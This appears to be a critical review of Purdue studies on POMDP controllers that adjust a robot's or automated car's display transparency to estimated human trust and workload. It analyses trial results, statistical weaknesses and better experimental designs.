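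In the 2018 maps, Case 1 and Case 2 use the same fitted model, so their policies differ because of the reward. Case 1 rewards trust and low workload, while Case 2 also penalises the user's errors heavily. High transparency gives the user the fullest evidence. After a report of no danger, Case 1 uses it when trust is probably low, in order to raise trust, but avoids it if the last report was correct and the user is probably in high workload. Case 2 uses higher transparency when trust is probably high, so that the user thinks more carefully before going in without protective gear.

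The same display can serve either aim because, in the model that Akash and colleagues fitted, high transparency tends to raise low trust and reduce high trust. After a warning of danger, the two policies hardly differ. Both mostly use the lower transparency levels, which keep trust high and workload low, because accepting the warning does little harm even if it is false.

### Reading the 2020 maps

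At ζ = 0.50, the controller never uses high transparency. It divides its choices between the other two levels:

| Recommendation | Last report | Display at ζ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | Faulty | Medium when high trust and high workload are both likely, otherwise low |
| Light armour | Correct | The same, but medium starts at a lower chance of high trust |
| Heavy armour | Faulty | Medium, whether trust is low or high |
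| Heavy armour | Correct | Low when trust is probably high and workload probably low, otherwise medium |

The controller chooses medium transparency most often because, in the fitted model, that level is best for relieving high workload and for raising low trust after a heavy-armour recommendation. The second and fourth rows show why the choice must depend on the recommendation. For a user with high trust and high workload, the controller chooses medium transparency for either recommendation. For a user with low trust, it chooses low transparency when the recommendation is light armour and medium when it is heavy armour, because the reward is higher for distrust of a light-armour recommendation and for trust in a heavy-armour one.

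At ζ = 0.91, the policy selects high transparency where the estimated probability of high trust is very high. At ζ = 0.95, it does so over more of the maps. Akash and colleagues explain that the images keep such users from over-trusting the robot and help them make the most informed decision possible. Only the concern about over-trust can have influenced the policy, because the reward does not depend on whether users can tell good advice from bad.

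A single agreement nearly always raises the trust estimate above 97%, so "very high" trust is common. The trust estimate is therefore at the right-hand edge of the maps much of the time, and near the left-hand edge for most of the rest. It seldom falls in the wide area between, except after someone rejects heavy armour. Workload estimates spread over the whole vertical axis. In practice, each policy comes close to a short set of rules based on the robot's latest recommendation, whether its last report was right, whether the user last agreed, and how quickly they have been answering.

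### Four buildings with one user

The following example uses the ζ = 0.50 policy, the fitted starting probabilities and the fitted emissions. The transition probabilities are invented for illustration, though they follow the general patterns in the fitted model:

| Building | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | High workload stays high | Low workload becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
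| 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The first building has no last experience, so none of the four maps applies. The example simply starts with the medium display. The beliefs below give the chance of high trust first and the chance of high workload second:

| Building | Recommendation | Display | Predicted belief | User's answer | Updated belief |
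|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Medium | 87%, 69% | Agrees, 3 s | Over 99%, 99% |
| 2 | Light | Medium | 80%, 60% | Disagrees, 2 s | 8%, 87% |
| 3 | Heavy | Medium | 96%, 46% | Agrees, 0.8 s | Over 99%, 22% |
| 4 | Heavy | Low | 98%, 24% | Disagrees, 3 s | 51%, 91% |

In Building 1, the robot reports no gunmen, the user accepts light armour after 3 seconds, and the building is empty. The controller now estimates that the user is almost certainly in a state of both high trust and high workload.

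**Building 2.** The robot again recommends light armour. With trust and workload both high, the map gives medium transparency. The user looks at the sensor bar, doubts the report and puts on heavy armour. Gunmen are inside, so the user was right. The trust estimate still drops to 8%, because the update depends only on the disagreement.

At building 3, the robot recommends heavy armour just after an error. In that situation, the policy uses medium transparency at any level of trust. Nearly everyone accepts heavy armour, so the prediction jumps from 8% to 96% before the user responds. The user then agrees quickly, which raises it above 99%, even though their opinion of the robot may not have changed since the start.

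At building 4, the controller drops the sensor bar and shows only the recommendation, because the robot's last report was correct, trust appears high and workload appears low. The user hesitates for 3 seconds and rejects the recommendation. The trust estimate falls only to 51%, because under the model the rejection is about equally likely to come from a loss of trust or from a high-trust user's occasional refusal. The workload estimate rises to 91%. The controller will show the sensor bar again if the next recommendation is also for heavy armour.

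With a weight of 0.91 or 0.95, the controller could have shown the thermal images after buildings 1 and 3, because the estimated probability of trust was close to 1, and then switched to a simpler display once the user disagreed.

### Rapid switching and how to limit it

The rapid display changes that Akash and colleagues acknowledge have two causes. The trust estimate can swing from one edge of the map to the other after a single answer, and the controller often switches to a different map. From one building to the next, the recommendation stays the same half the time, and the correctness of the last report stays the same 58% of the time. Both stay the same only 29% of the time, so the controller switches maps about 71% of the time, even if its belief about the user is steady.

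Some of these changes are useful because the best display depends on the recommendation. Others may result from differences between Q-values that are too small to estimate precisely from the data. The controller also applies no penalty for switching.

A designer could require a minimum gain in value before the controller switches displays. If the current display has a value of −90.4 and another has −90.0, a margin of 1 would keep the current display. This prevents switches that hardly matter and still allows important ones. Choosing the margin takes some care because the reward is a weighted mixture of two kinds of time and its units change with ζ.

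The controller could also hold each display for a minimum number of buildings. Users would easily get used to this, but it would stop the controller from responding when the recommendation changes, which happens every second building on average. With a minimum of three buildings, the user would often see a display chosen for the other kind of armour.

The most thorough approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the display changes. The controller would have to treat the previous display as a visible part of the state, which raises the number of states from 4 to 12. Value iteration would then balance the penalty against the benefits over several buildings, and the resulting policy might switch once now to avoid switching twice later. Setting the size of the penalty would require measuring how much longer people take, and how many more mistakes they make, on the first building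 after a change of display.

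## Testing the adaptive policy against fixed transparency

The Purdue group tested its controllers on people in 2018 and 2020. Participants played the same kind of reconnaissance mission as the people whose data had trained the models, but in some missions a controller chose the display for each building.

### The 2018 trial

Akash and colleagues recruited 81 people, aged 24 to 71, on Mechanical Turk. Each played three missions of 14 buildings. In the first mission, the baseline, the robot used a transparency level chosen at random. The Case 1 controller (which rewards trust and low workload) and the Case 2 controller (which also penalises the user's errors) ran the other two missions, in random order.

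| Measure | Overall test | Pairwise differences |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | F(2,158) = 1.81, p = 0.167 | Not tested |
| Average response time | F(2,126) = 20.32, p < 0.0001 | Case 2 faster than baseline (p = 0.002); Case 1 faster than Case 2 (p = 0.0008) |
| Injuries | F(2,134) = 15.76, p < 0.0001 | Case 1 fewer than baseline (p = 0.008); Case 2 fewer than Case 1 (p = 0.002) |
| Correct decisions | F(2,156) = 0.32, p = 0.724 | Not tested |
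| Total mission time | F(2,128) = 9.22, p = 0.0002 | Case 1 shorter than baseline (p = 0.044); Case 2 shorter than baseline (p = 0.0002) |

With either controller, people answered faster, got injured less often and finished sooner than in the baseline mission. The number of recommendations they accepted did not change significantly, and they did not make more correct decisions. Case 1 therefore did not raise compliance, although its reward favoured trust. Akash and colleagues observed slightly fewer accepted recommendations under Case 2 and read this as lower trust, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

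The group removed outliers separately for each measure. The degrees of freedom imply that the compliance analysis kept 80 of the 81 people, but the response time analysis kept only 64 and the mission time analysis 65. About a fifth of the participants are missing from the two results on speed, and the rows of the table describe partly different people. The weakest result, the shorter mission time under Case 1, would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three pairs, which triples the p-value to 0.13.

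### Practice as a rival explanation

The baseline mission always came first. People usually get faster as they learn an interface, and someone who has just lost two minutes to an injury has a good reason to wear the gear next time. Both effects would improve results in the second and third missions whatever the robot displayed. Randomising the order of Case 1 and Case 2 doesn't remove them from comparisons with the baseline, because both cases followed it for every participant.

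Akash and colleagues may already have had the data to measure the effect of practice. The 79 participants whose data were used to build the 2018 model had each played three missions at fixed transparency. If the order of the levels varied between participants, comparing first missions with later ones at the same level would show how much people improve without a controller. They do not report this comparison.

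The baseline was also weak. It used low, medium and high transparency about equally often, so its average performance is roughly the average of the three levels. A designer who wanted a fixed display would choose the best level, and a controller that outperforms the average may still do worse than that level.

The comparison between the two controllers has neither problem, since the same people used both in random order. Case 2 led to slower answers and fewer injuries than Case 1, as expected from its heavy penalty for misses. The most reliable result of the 2018 trial is that changing the reward changed people's behavior in the intended direction. Akash and colleagues report no test of whether Case 2 also shortened missions compared with Case 1.

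### Fewer injuries without better judgement

If injuries fall while the number of correct decisions stays the same, needless use of the gear must have risen by the same amount.

Signal detection theory separates the two possible causes of such a change. Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023), in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, use it to measure how well people tell an aid's correct advice from its mistakes, and it applies equally well to telling dangerous buildings from safe ones. Let H be the share of dangerous buildings where the participant wears the gear, F the share of safe buildings where they wear it, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

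d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the participant distinguishes danger from safety. Bias, c, measures how much evidence they need before wearing the gear, so a lower value means more caution. Here is an invented participant who has seven dangerous and seven safe buildings in each mission:

| | First mission | Later mission |
|---|---|---|
| Wears gear when there is danger | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
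| Wears gear when there is none | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Correct decisions | 9 | 9 |
| Injuries | 3 | 2 |
| Search and recovery time | 490 s | 390 s |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bias c | 0.19 | −0.19 |

This participant has one fewer injury and finishes 100 seconds sooner, but is no better at recognising danger. The 2018 averages show a similar pattern. Nothing in them suggests that people used the extra evidence to tell good recommendations from bad ones. They don't prove that judgement stayed constant, though, because a non-significant result may hide a small improvement and the researchers dropped different people from different measures.

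More caution is still a benefit in a task where misses carry such a heavy penalty. However, a designer could probably achieve it with much less effort, for example by advising people beforehand to wear the gear unless they are nearly sure a building is safe.

### The 2020 trials

For the 2020 article, Akash and colleagues ran two new trials and randomised the order of all three missions in each. They recruited 120 people for the first and 104 for the second, and excluded slow responders using the same 40-second cut-off as before. They analysed the remaining participants together with the people whose behaviour they had used to train the model.

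| Study | People analysed | Missions each person played |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 196 | Fixed low, fixed medium, fixed high |
| First trial | 100 | Fixed high, ζ = 0.50, ζ = 0.95 |
| Second trial | 97 | Fixed medium, fixed high, ζ = 0.91 |

The researchers scored each mission by its total decision reward and its total response-time reward, both in seconds. For each measure, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates an average for each transparency policy and an offset for each participant. They then compared this model with one that ignored the policy.

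The policy had a highly significant effect on decisions (χ²(6) = 229.62) and on response time (χ²(6) = 230.07). Six policies should give five degrees of freedom, and the article does not explain the sixth, but with values this large the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

These tests establish only that the six policies do not all have the same average. The gap between fixed low and fixed high could produce such a result by itself, even if the controllers were useless. Akash and colleagues report no tests between individual policies, so their main findings rest on the order of the averages in a bar chart:

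- Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions, followed by medium and then low.
- People answered faster with low and medium transparency than with high.
- The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high on both measures, and came closer to fixed high as ζ increased.
- The policy for ζ = 0.91 led to better decisions than fixed medium, but slower answers.

No adaptive policy led to decisions as good as those people made when they always saw the thermal images. In the abstract, Akash and colleagues write that "human-automation team performance can be optimized" by updating transparency with their control policy. In the conclusion, they claim more modestly that the controllers managed the trade-off between decisions and response time according to a tuning parameter, ζ. The averages support this second claim, since a higher ζ moved people towards better decisions and slower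 answers. But the controllers' intermediate scores on each measure don't establish whether any of them outperformed a fixed display.

### Comparing the controller with a coin toss

Suppose a designer tosses a coin before each mission and uses low transparency for heads and high for tails. Over many missions, the average decision reward and the average response time both fall halfway between those of the two fixed levels. Weighting the coin towards tails moves both averages closer to those of fixed high transparency. Tossing the coin between medium and high instead gives better decisions than fixed medium, but slower responses. So coin tosses can reproduce the pattern the group found for its controllers, without any information about the user.

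A useful controller has to do better than the coin, which means getting better decisions for the same response time. Write D for the average seconds lost through decisions and R for the average seconds spent answering, with subscripts for low, high and adaptive. The share of high-transparency missions that gives the coin the same response time as the controller is:

q = (R_A − R_L) / (R_H − R_L)

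The controller's advantage over that coin, in seconds per mission, is:

q·D_H + (1 − q)·D_L − D_A

The following invented figures show how the comparison can turn out:

| Policy | Decision cost | Response time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low | 125 s | 25 s | 150 s |
| Fixed medium | 115 s | 27 s | 142 s |
| Fixed high | 95 s | 45 s | 140 s |
| Adaptive | 105 s | 35 s | 140 s |

The adaptive policy falls between low and high transparency on both response time and decision cost. An even mix of low- and high-transparency missions would have the same response time, 35 seconds, and a decision cost of 110 seconds, which is 5 seconds more than the adaptive policy's. A mix of medium and high transparency, with 44% of missions at high, would also match the response time, but its decision cost would be 106.1 seconds, only 1.1 seconds more than the adaptive policy's. On total time, the adaptive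 policy ties with showing the images every time.

The adaptive policy could also score between low and high transparency on both measures and still clearly outperform every fixed level. For example, a decision cost of 98 seconds and a response time of 30 seconds would both fall in that range, but their total would be at least 12 seconds lower than that of any fixed level.

Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, give the general form of this argument. They study rules that use what is known about each person to decide who receives a treatment, such as a drug or a campaign message. They propose scoring a rule by its average outcome minus that of a random rule that treats the same proportion of people. In their illustration, one rule treats 80% of people and another treats 20%. The first has the better average outcome because the treatment helps and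 more people get it. But it does worse than treating a random 80%, while the second does better than treating a random 20%.

Thermal images are like a treatment that helps decisions but takes time. The controllers show them more often as ζ rises, so we would expect better decisions at higher ζ even if the controllers showed the images at the wrong moments. Imai and Li's measure would need some adaptation because it covers a single choice between treating and not treating, whereas the controller chooses among three displays 15 times and each choice can affect later ones. Comparing whole missions avoids most of this difficulty.

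The comparison needs only the average scores for each policy, so the group could make it without recruiting anyone. The article plots these averages but does not give them as numbers or add them together. It also does not report how often each controller showed each display.

### Scoring each policy by its own reward

A controller should at least do well on the weighted reward it is meant to maximise. Even without the exact averages, the fitted model shows how hard this is at the higher values of ζ.

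At ζ = 0.95, a second of decision cost counts as much as 19 seconds of response time. Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions, so the adaptive policy is better only if it saves more than 19 seconds of response time for every second it adds to decision cost. According to the fitted response-time curves, a user who is always in high workload takes 44.5 seconds on average to give 15 answers, and a user who is always in low workload takes 10.5 seconds, so any display could save at most about 34 seconds per mission. If the adaptive policy's decision cost is more than 1.8 seconds above that of fixed high transparency, fixed high transparency is better by the adaptive policy's own weighting.

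An injury adds 16 seconds more than heavy armour would have, so one extra injury in nine missions cancels the benefit. For ζ = 0.91, the limit is 3.4 seconds, or about one extra injury in five missions. The real limits are probably tighter, because people who always saw the images were surely not under high workload at every building, and people with the adaptive display surely were at some. A designer who cares this much about decisions has little reason to show less than the full evidence.

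The policy for ζ = 0.50 has the best chance of showing a benefit, because it weights both kinds of time equally. The same 100 people used this policy and fixed high transparency, so comparing each person's total time in the two missions would show which was faster. A comparison with fixed medium transparency would be more interesting, since this policy shows the medium display more than any other, but no one used both.

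### Comparing people with the always-cautious strategy

Even if the adaptive policy beat every fixed display, that would not prove that the robot is helpful. If a participant ignores the robot and always wears heavy armour, their decisions add exactly 105 seconds to each mission. They also have nothing to read, and if they answer at the average speed of the low-workload state, their 15 answers take 10.5 seconds, for a total of about 116 seconds.

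A participant who studies the evidence and judges every building correctly has a decision penalty of 75 seconds. Adding response time at the average speed of the high-workload state brings their total to about 120 seconds, which is longer than if they ignored the robot. Perfect judgement saves time only if the participant is in high workload at fewer than about 88% of the buildings.

Realistic judgement leaves much less room for extra reading time. The hypothetical user from the discussion of the reward rejected 80% of faulty all-clears and 10% of correct ones. If that user also accepted every recommendation of heavy armour, their decisions would account for about 93 seconds. That is 12 seconds less than with constant caution, a saving that less than 0.8 seconds of extra reading per building would cancel.

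This calculation is more about the task than the controllers. When the best simple strategy is to ignore the aid, the choice of display can do little to reduce total time. On the chart of decision rewards, ignoring the aid would be a horizontal line at −105 seconds. Under any policy whose average falls below that line, people did worse than they would have without a robot. Akash and colleagues do not discuss this benchmark.

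### Comparing results from different groups of people

The six policies form 15 pairs. For eight of these pairs, the same people tried both policies, while the other seven compare separate groups of people. No one who used a controller also played a mission with fixed low transparency, so the finding that the controllers led to better decisions than low transparency comes entirely from comparing different people.

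All three samples played with fixed high transparency, so a researcher could calculate how much each policy differs from that condition within its own sample and then compare these differences. The mixed-effects model does something similar by giving each participant an individual offset. Very different averages under fixed high transparency would suggest that the samples differ in other ways too, but the article does not report these averages separately.

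There is some reason to check this, because the 40-second rule removed 17% of people in the first trial and 7% in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 45. The first group may have been less attentive, or its displays may have caused more long pauses.

The rule has another drawback in a trial, because response time is one of the outcomes. If a display makes some people stop and puzzle for 45 seconds, removing those people makes the display look faster than it was. Everyone played several missions, so removing a person removes all of their scores and doesn't unbalance the comparison between policies. But it hides the worst delays, which matter most for a controller that is supposed to prevent overload.

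### A simulated trial with a random control

Herse and colleagues tested a different POMDP controller with a control condition that the Purdue trials lack. Their aid helps people decide whether chest X-rays show pneumonia. Before each block of cases, the controller chooses whether to add a disclaimer, ask the user for more information, or add nothing. They compared this aid with one that never adds anything and one that chooses among the three options at random. The users were simulated, with decision habits taken from an earlier experiment on real people.

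Final accuracy was 63% with the controller, 58% with the plain aid and 55% with the random one. The random condition separates the effect of adapting the interface to the user from the effect of simply varying it. But users did worse with the random aid than with the plain one, which shows that a random control can be easier to beat than a fixed one, so a trial needs both.

The result is weaker evidence for tracking trust than it first appears, because the controller might have outperformed the random aid just by using the more helpful options more often. The random aid used the three options equally often, whatever mix the controller used. Herse and colleagues also had no condition in which the aid always showed the disclaimer or always asked for more information. Each simulated user's responses depended on the option shown and the difficulty of the case, not on earlier blocks, so the best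 strategy was to find the option that suited each user and stay with it. This strategy personalises the aid but doesn't require the user's trust to change during the task.

The aid was right 60% of the time, so a user who accepted all its advice would also have been right 60% of the time. Users did worse than that with the plain and random aids, and only 3 percentage points better with the controller.

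### A decisive test

A convincing trial would have to show that the controller beats the best fixed display, and that it does so because it estimates the user's state. Four conditions would be enough:

1. The adaptive controller chooses the display.
2. The robot always uses the fixed level with the lowest total time in earlier data. Choosing this level beforehand avoids picking a winner that was merely lucky in the new trial.
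3. A context rule chooses the display from the recommendation and the robot's last result, and ignores the user. For example, it could show the thermal images with light-armour recommendations and the bare recommendation with heavy-armour ones, which people nearly always accept anyway.
4. A yoked participant gets a copy of the displays that the controller chose for somebody else.

Yoking is an old technique in research on adaptive automation. Prinzel (1998) used it in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* to test whether brain signals could guide task allocation, randomly assigning 36 people to an experimental, yoked or control group.

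For the reconnaissance mission, the yoked participant should also get the same buildings and robot reports as their partner, in the same order. Each display then still fits the recommendation and the robot's last result, and the display changes the same number of times for both participants. The conditions differ only in whether the display responds to the participant's own behaviour. If people do equally well in both, the estimates of trust and workload contribute nothing, however well the controller performs against a fixed display.

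*Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar experiment for individualised treatment rules. Researchers randomly assign some people to the rule and the rest to random treatment, with the same share of people treated in each group. If the shares end up different, they weight the results to correct for this. Yoking makes the correction unnecessary because both groups see exactly the same mix of displays.

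The context rule matters because the Purdue policies depend heavily on the robot's recommendation. A controller could beat every fixed transparency level just by showing less evidence when the robot recommends heavy armour. If the context rule did equally well, a designer could leave out the POMDP and the data needed to fit it.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, should be total time, because participants have to minimise it. Separate rejection rates for correct and faulty recommendations would also show whether participants judge the recommendations better or are just more cautious. Attention checks should come during the practice buildings, before the researchers assign anyone to a condition, so that no display can affect who stays in the sample.

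Such a trial would need more people than the earlier ones, or missions in which chance matters less. When the contents of the buildings are random, the decision cost of a participant who always follows the robot has a standard deviation of about 25 seconds per mission, and the difference between two such missions has a standard deviation of about 36 seconds. A trial with 100 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 seconds. It would need about 400 people to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 5 seconds.

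Giving every mission the same contents would remove most of this noise. With 20 buildings, for example, the robot could give 7 correct all-clears, 7 correct warnings, 3 misses and 3 false alarms, in random order. Someone who always followed the robot would then have a decision cost of 160 seconds in every mission, and scores would vary only with people's choices.

The researchers should also change the penalties or make the robot more reliable, so that ignoring it is no longer the best simple strategy. The group limited its studies to three missions to avoid tiring people. Each participant could therefore play three of the four conditions, with the combinations and their order balanced across participants.

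## Carrying the method to supervised driving

In 2020, Akash and colleagues, now including Teruhisa Misu of the Honda Research Institute, adapted the trust and workload model to hands-off Level 2 driving in a city. The reconnaissance robot only gives advice, so nothing happens until the participant chooses, whereas a Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver watches and steps in when necessary. Under the definitions of the engineering association SAE International, a Level 3 car lets the driver do other things until it asks for help, and a Level 4 car needs no supervision within its operating area.

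Supervised driving provides neither of the signals that the earlier controllers used, compliance and response time. Compliance, as Akash and colleagues defined it for the reconnaissance mission, requires a recommendation that the user can agree with, but a supervising driver receives no recommendations. The driving model instead uses reliance, which means leaving the automation in control. There is also no response time to measure because the driver has no question to answer, so the model uses the driver's gaze direction as its sign of workload.

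Reliance is harder to interpret than compliance because it requires no action. A driver who has checked the junction and decided the car is handling it looks the same as one who hasn't noticed a pedestrian. Overload is also more dangerous than in the reconnaissance mission, because a late takeover can cause a collision, while a slow answer in the mission only wastes a few seconds. Jeevanandam and Jain cite evidence that drivers who monitor the automation too much sometimes have a higher cognitive load than they would when driving manually.

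### The simulator study

Sixteen people aged 18 to 30 supervised what they believed was an automated car in a simulator at Virginia Tech. The simulator was actually playing a recording of a researcher's drive. Participants could brake to stop the car or steer to pull over, and the automation resumed when they released the brake.

The transparency choice was whether to display augmented-reality boxes over the road scene, blue around pedestrians and red around vehicles. Each participant completed eight drives of four to five minutes, one for each combination of boxes (on or off), traffic (low or high) and pedestrians (absent or present). Three intersections in each drive supplied the data:

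| | Cars only | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Low traffic | 4 cars | 2 cars, 4 pedestrians |
| High traffic | 8 cars | 4 cars, 8 pedestrians |

Akash and colleagues defined the car's reliability by where it stopped. Reliability was low if the car crossed the stop line or stopped less than 5 metres before it, medium if it stopped 5 to 15 metres before it, and high if it stopped more than 15 metres before it. This is closer to a measure of caution, and they compare it to how aggressively a car drives. A car that stops 16 metres before the line, more than three car lengths away, counts as highly reliable, although many drivers would find that odd.

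The boxes mark every visible car and pedestrian but don't show where the automated car will stop. They may help a driver notice a hazard, but they can't directly show whether the automation is about to behave reliably, which the driver would need to know to calibrate trust as the study defines it.

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers labelled each fixation by hand as road, vehicle, pedestrian, sidewalk or other. A controller in a real car would need software to do this labelling instantly. Six people's data were incomplete or of poor quality. The remaining ten each completed eight drives with three intersections per drive, which gave 240 sequences. Each sequence ran from three seconds before the intersection to three seconds after it, at 25 frames a second. The dataset therefore has at least 36,000 frames, but from only ten drivers.

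### Letting trust and workload affect each other

The reconnaissance model let trust and workload change independently once the action was known. In the driving model, each depends on the previous values of both:

p(s′_T, s′_W | s_T, s_W, a) = p(s′_T | s_T, s_W, a) · p(s′_W | s_T, s_W, a)

Here s_T and s_W are the current trust and workload, s′_T and s′_W are their next values, and a combines the boxes, the car's reliability and the scene. The first factor lets the boxes affect a relaxed driver's trust differently from an overloaded driver's. The second lets a distrustful driver become overloaded more easily.

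The equation still assumes that, given the present states and the action, the next trust state says nothing about the next workload state. This keeps the model smaller than a fully joint one. With the inputs that Akash and colleagues eventually selected, the numbers of free transition probabilities would be:

| Structure | Free transition probabilities |
|---|---|
| Trust and workload independent | 36 |
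| Coupled, as in the driving model | 72 |
| Fully joint | 144 |

They also kept the assumption that trust affects only reliance and workload affects only gaze, but they acknowledge evidence against both parts. Earlier research found that trust predicts reliance less well when workload is high, and other studies found correlations between trust and gaze. They hope the coupling between the hidden states will account for these effects.

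### Selecting and fitting the model

Akash and colleagues decided which inputs the model needed by comparing versions in which trust and workload responded to different subsets of them. Every version kept reliability as an input to trust. They tested each version with 3-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into three parts, fits the model to two and measures how well it predicts the third. They repeated this 24 times for each version, dividing the data differently each time.

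They then chose the version with the lowest Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood. The 2k term normally compensates for the fact that extra parameters improve the fit to the data used for fitting. Akash and colleagues calculated L from the held-out data, where overfitting already lowers the score, so their version penalises complexity twice. This did not affect the choice, because the selected model also had the highest average validation likelihood.

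In the selected model, reliability and the boxes affect both trust and workload, while the presence of pedestrians affects only workload. The model does not include traffic density, which also had no significant effect on participants' questionnaire responses.

This is a better check than the group reported for the reconnaissance model, but it doesn't show that the model works for new drivers. Each of the three parts contained one intersection from every condition for every participant, so the model was always tested on people whose data had also been used to fit it. Leaving out one driver at a time would have tested how well the model predicts new drivers, which a car manufacturer needs to know.

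For the final fit, the group ran its modified Baum-Welch algorithm from 1,000 different starting guesses. This guards against local optima but can't make up for having few drivers. The selected model has 84 free parameters, counting the transition, emission and starting probabilities.

The estimated probability that a sequence starts in high trust is 1.0. In the fitted model, low-trust drivers never rely on the automation and high-trust drivers almost always do, so the trust state is again little more than a record of current behaviour. The starting value therefore means that practically nobody had taken over three seconds before the intersection, which is weak evidence that everyone trusted the car.

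Akash and colleagues examined the fitted model by simulating how trust and workload would develop under constant conditions. In most cases, trust fell faster without the boxes and ended no higher than with them. The chance of high workload settled at an equal or lower level without them. When reliability was high, trust stayed very high whatever the display. When reliability was medium, trust declined over time, possibly because drivers weren't sure how to judge a car that stopped an intermediate distance from the line.

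### Whether scattered gaze means high workload

Akash and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which of the two workload states to call "high". They chose the one with the more scattered gaze, as measured by entropy:

S = −Σ E(o|s_W) ln E(o|s_W)

The sum covers the five gaze categories. A driver who looks at the road 80% of the time and at each of the other categories 5% has an entropy of 0.78. A driver who looks at all five equally has an entropy of 1.61, the maximum. In the fitted model, low-workload drivers looked mostly at the road and vehicles, while high-workload drivers looked more at pedestrians, the sidewalk and other things.

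The reasoning is that monitoring the surroundings more takes more mental effort, which is plausible at a crowded crossing. But the "other" category includes the sky, buildings and the car's interior, so a bored driver gazing at shop fronts would count as highly loaded. A driver who trusts the car enough to stop watching the road might too, and the model would then record trust as workload. Mental load can also make drivers look around less, since those absorbed in a conversation or mental arithmetic tend to stare at the road ahead.

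The label also makes one of the main findings partly circular. In the model, pedestrians raise workload, but looking at pedestrians is one of the signs of high workload, and drivers can do that only when pedestrians are present. The pedestrian scenes also had half as many cars, so drivers had fewer chances to look at cars, which is associated with low workload.

The boxes cause a similar problem because they are meant to attract attention. A blue box that draws the driver's eyes to a pedestrian raises the workload estimate, and a red box that draws them to a car lowers it. The model uses the same emission probabilities with and without boxes, so it can't distinguish a display that is working as intended from one that is overloading the driver.

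The frame rate makes the model overconfident. A glance of a third of a second fills about eight frames, and the model treats each frame as a new observation. If drivers were twice as likely to look at the sidewalk under high workload as under low, one such glance there could multiply the odds of high workload by up to 256.

Akash and colleagues report no comparison of the workload state with participants' own ratings.

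### Rewarding trust that matches reliability

The reward for each frame depends on the driver's trust and the car's reliability:

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

This expresses trust calibration more directly than the reconnaissance reward, which gave no credit for telling good advice from bad. In the driving model, changes in trust depend on the car's current reliability, so the reward can favor a display that helps drivers take over when the car is driving badly and leave it alone otherwise.

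The table has no term for workload. The policy still depends on workload because workload affects how trust changes. Suppose that a driver has low trust in a highly reliable car, and that the chances of moving to high trust by the next frame are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Boxes on | Boxes off |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| High workload | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If the chance of reaching high trust is p, the expected reward for that frame is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. For a driver in low workload, it is −0.80 with the boxes and −0.90 without. For a driver in high workload, it is −0.94 with the boxes and −0.90 without. A controller maximizing reward only one frame ahead would therefore show the boxes when workload is low and hide them when it is high.

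The controller hides them only because they slow the recovery of trust. If a driver's trust were already well calibrated and unlikely to change, relieving even severe overload would not increase the controller's reward. A designer who cares about tired drivers or slow takeovers would have to add a workload penalty.

Later Purdue work also suggests that the coupling is weak. Jeevanandam and Jain cite Akash's thesis, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, as evidence of this and leave the coupling out of their model of drivers. The 2020 driving policy responds to workload only through the coupling, so if the coupling is weak, that response depends on small differences estimated from ten people.

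### When the policy shows the boxes

Akash and colleagues computed the policy with Q-MDP, as before. It turns the boxes on or off according to the estimated trust and workload:

| Car's reliability | No pedestrians | Pedestrians present |
|---|---|---|
| Low | On | On |
| Medium | On when trust and workload are both low | Sometimes on at high workload too |
| High | On only when workload is low | Sometimes on at high workload too |

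The rule for low reliability is surprising. High trust lowers the reward by one point when reliability is low, and in the simulations the boxes helped keep trust high even then. A controller that maximizes reward only at the present intersection would therefore seem to do better by hiding them. Akash and colleagues explain that the boxes let the driver make an informed decision and avoid mistrust, but the reward has no term for informed decisions.

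The way the controller plans ahead may be part of the answer. It treats all combinations of reliability and scene as equally likely at every step, so it plans as if the car could become reliable, or the pedestrians disappear, in the next frame. In the study, these conditions stayed the same throughout an intersection. The controller may therefore be keeping trust high for reliable driving that won't come before the driver has to decide. Treating reliability and pedestrians as visible parts of the state, which usually persist from frame to frame, would fix this and require only 24 states.

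To explain the exception for pedestrians, Akash and colleagues suggest that drivers see pedestrians as a risk and trust the car less if the boxes are absent. But in the selected model, pedestrians can affect trust only by changing workload, which then affects trust at a later frame. The exception therefore depends on this indirect effect, and estimates from another ten drivers could easily reverse it.

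Akash and colleagues did not test the policy on drivers and left a real-time trial to future work. The 2020 article shows that the method can produce a policy for supervised driving, but not that the policy calibrates trust or makes takeovers safer.

### Later studies with drivers and passengers

*Context-Adaptive Management of Drivers' Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for Level 3 cars that detects when a driver trusts the car too much or too little, then changes the car's style of communication to warn or encourage them. Trust moved in the intended direction in both cases, and the average period of miscalibrated trust fell by about 40%. This is better evidence for adapting to drivers' trust than a computed policy is. However, an encouraging message can raise trust without helping the driver recognise the next situation that the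 car can't handle.

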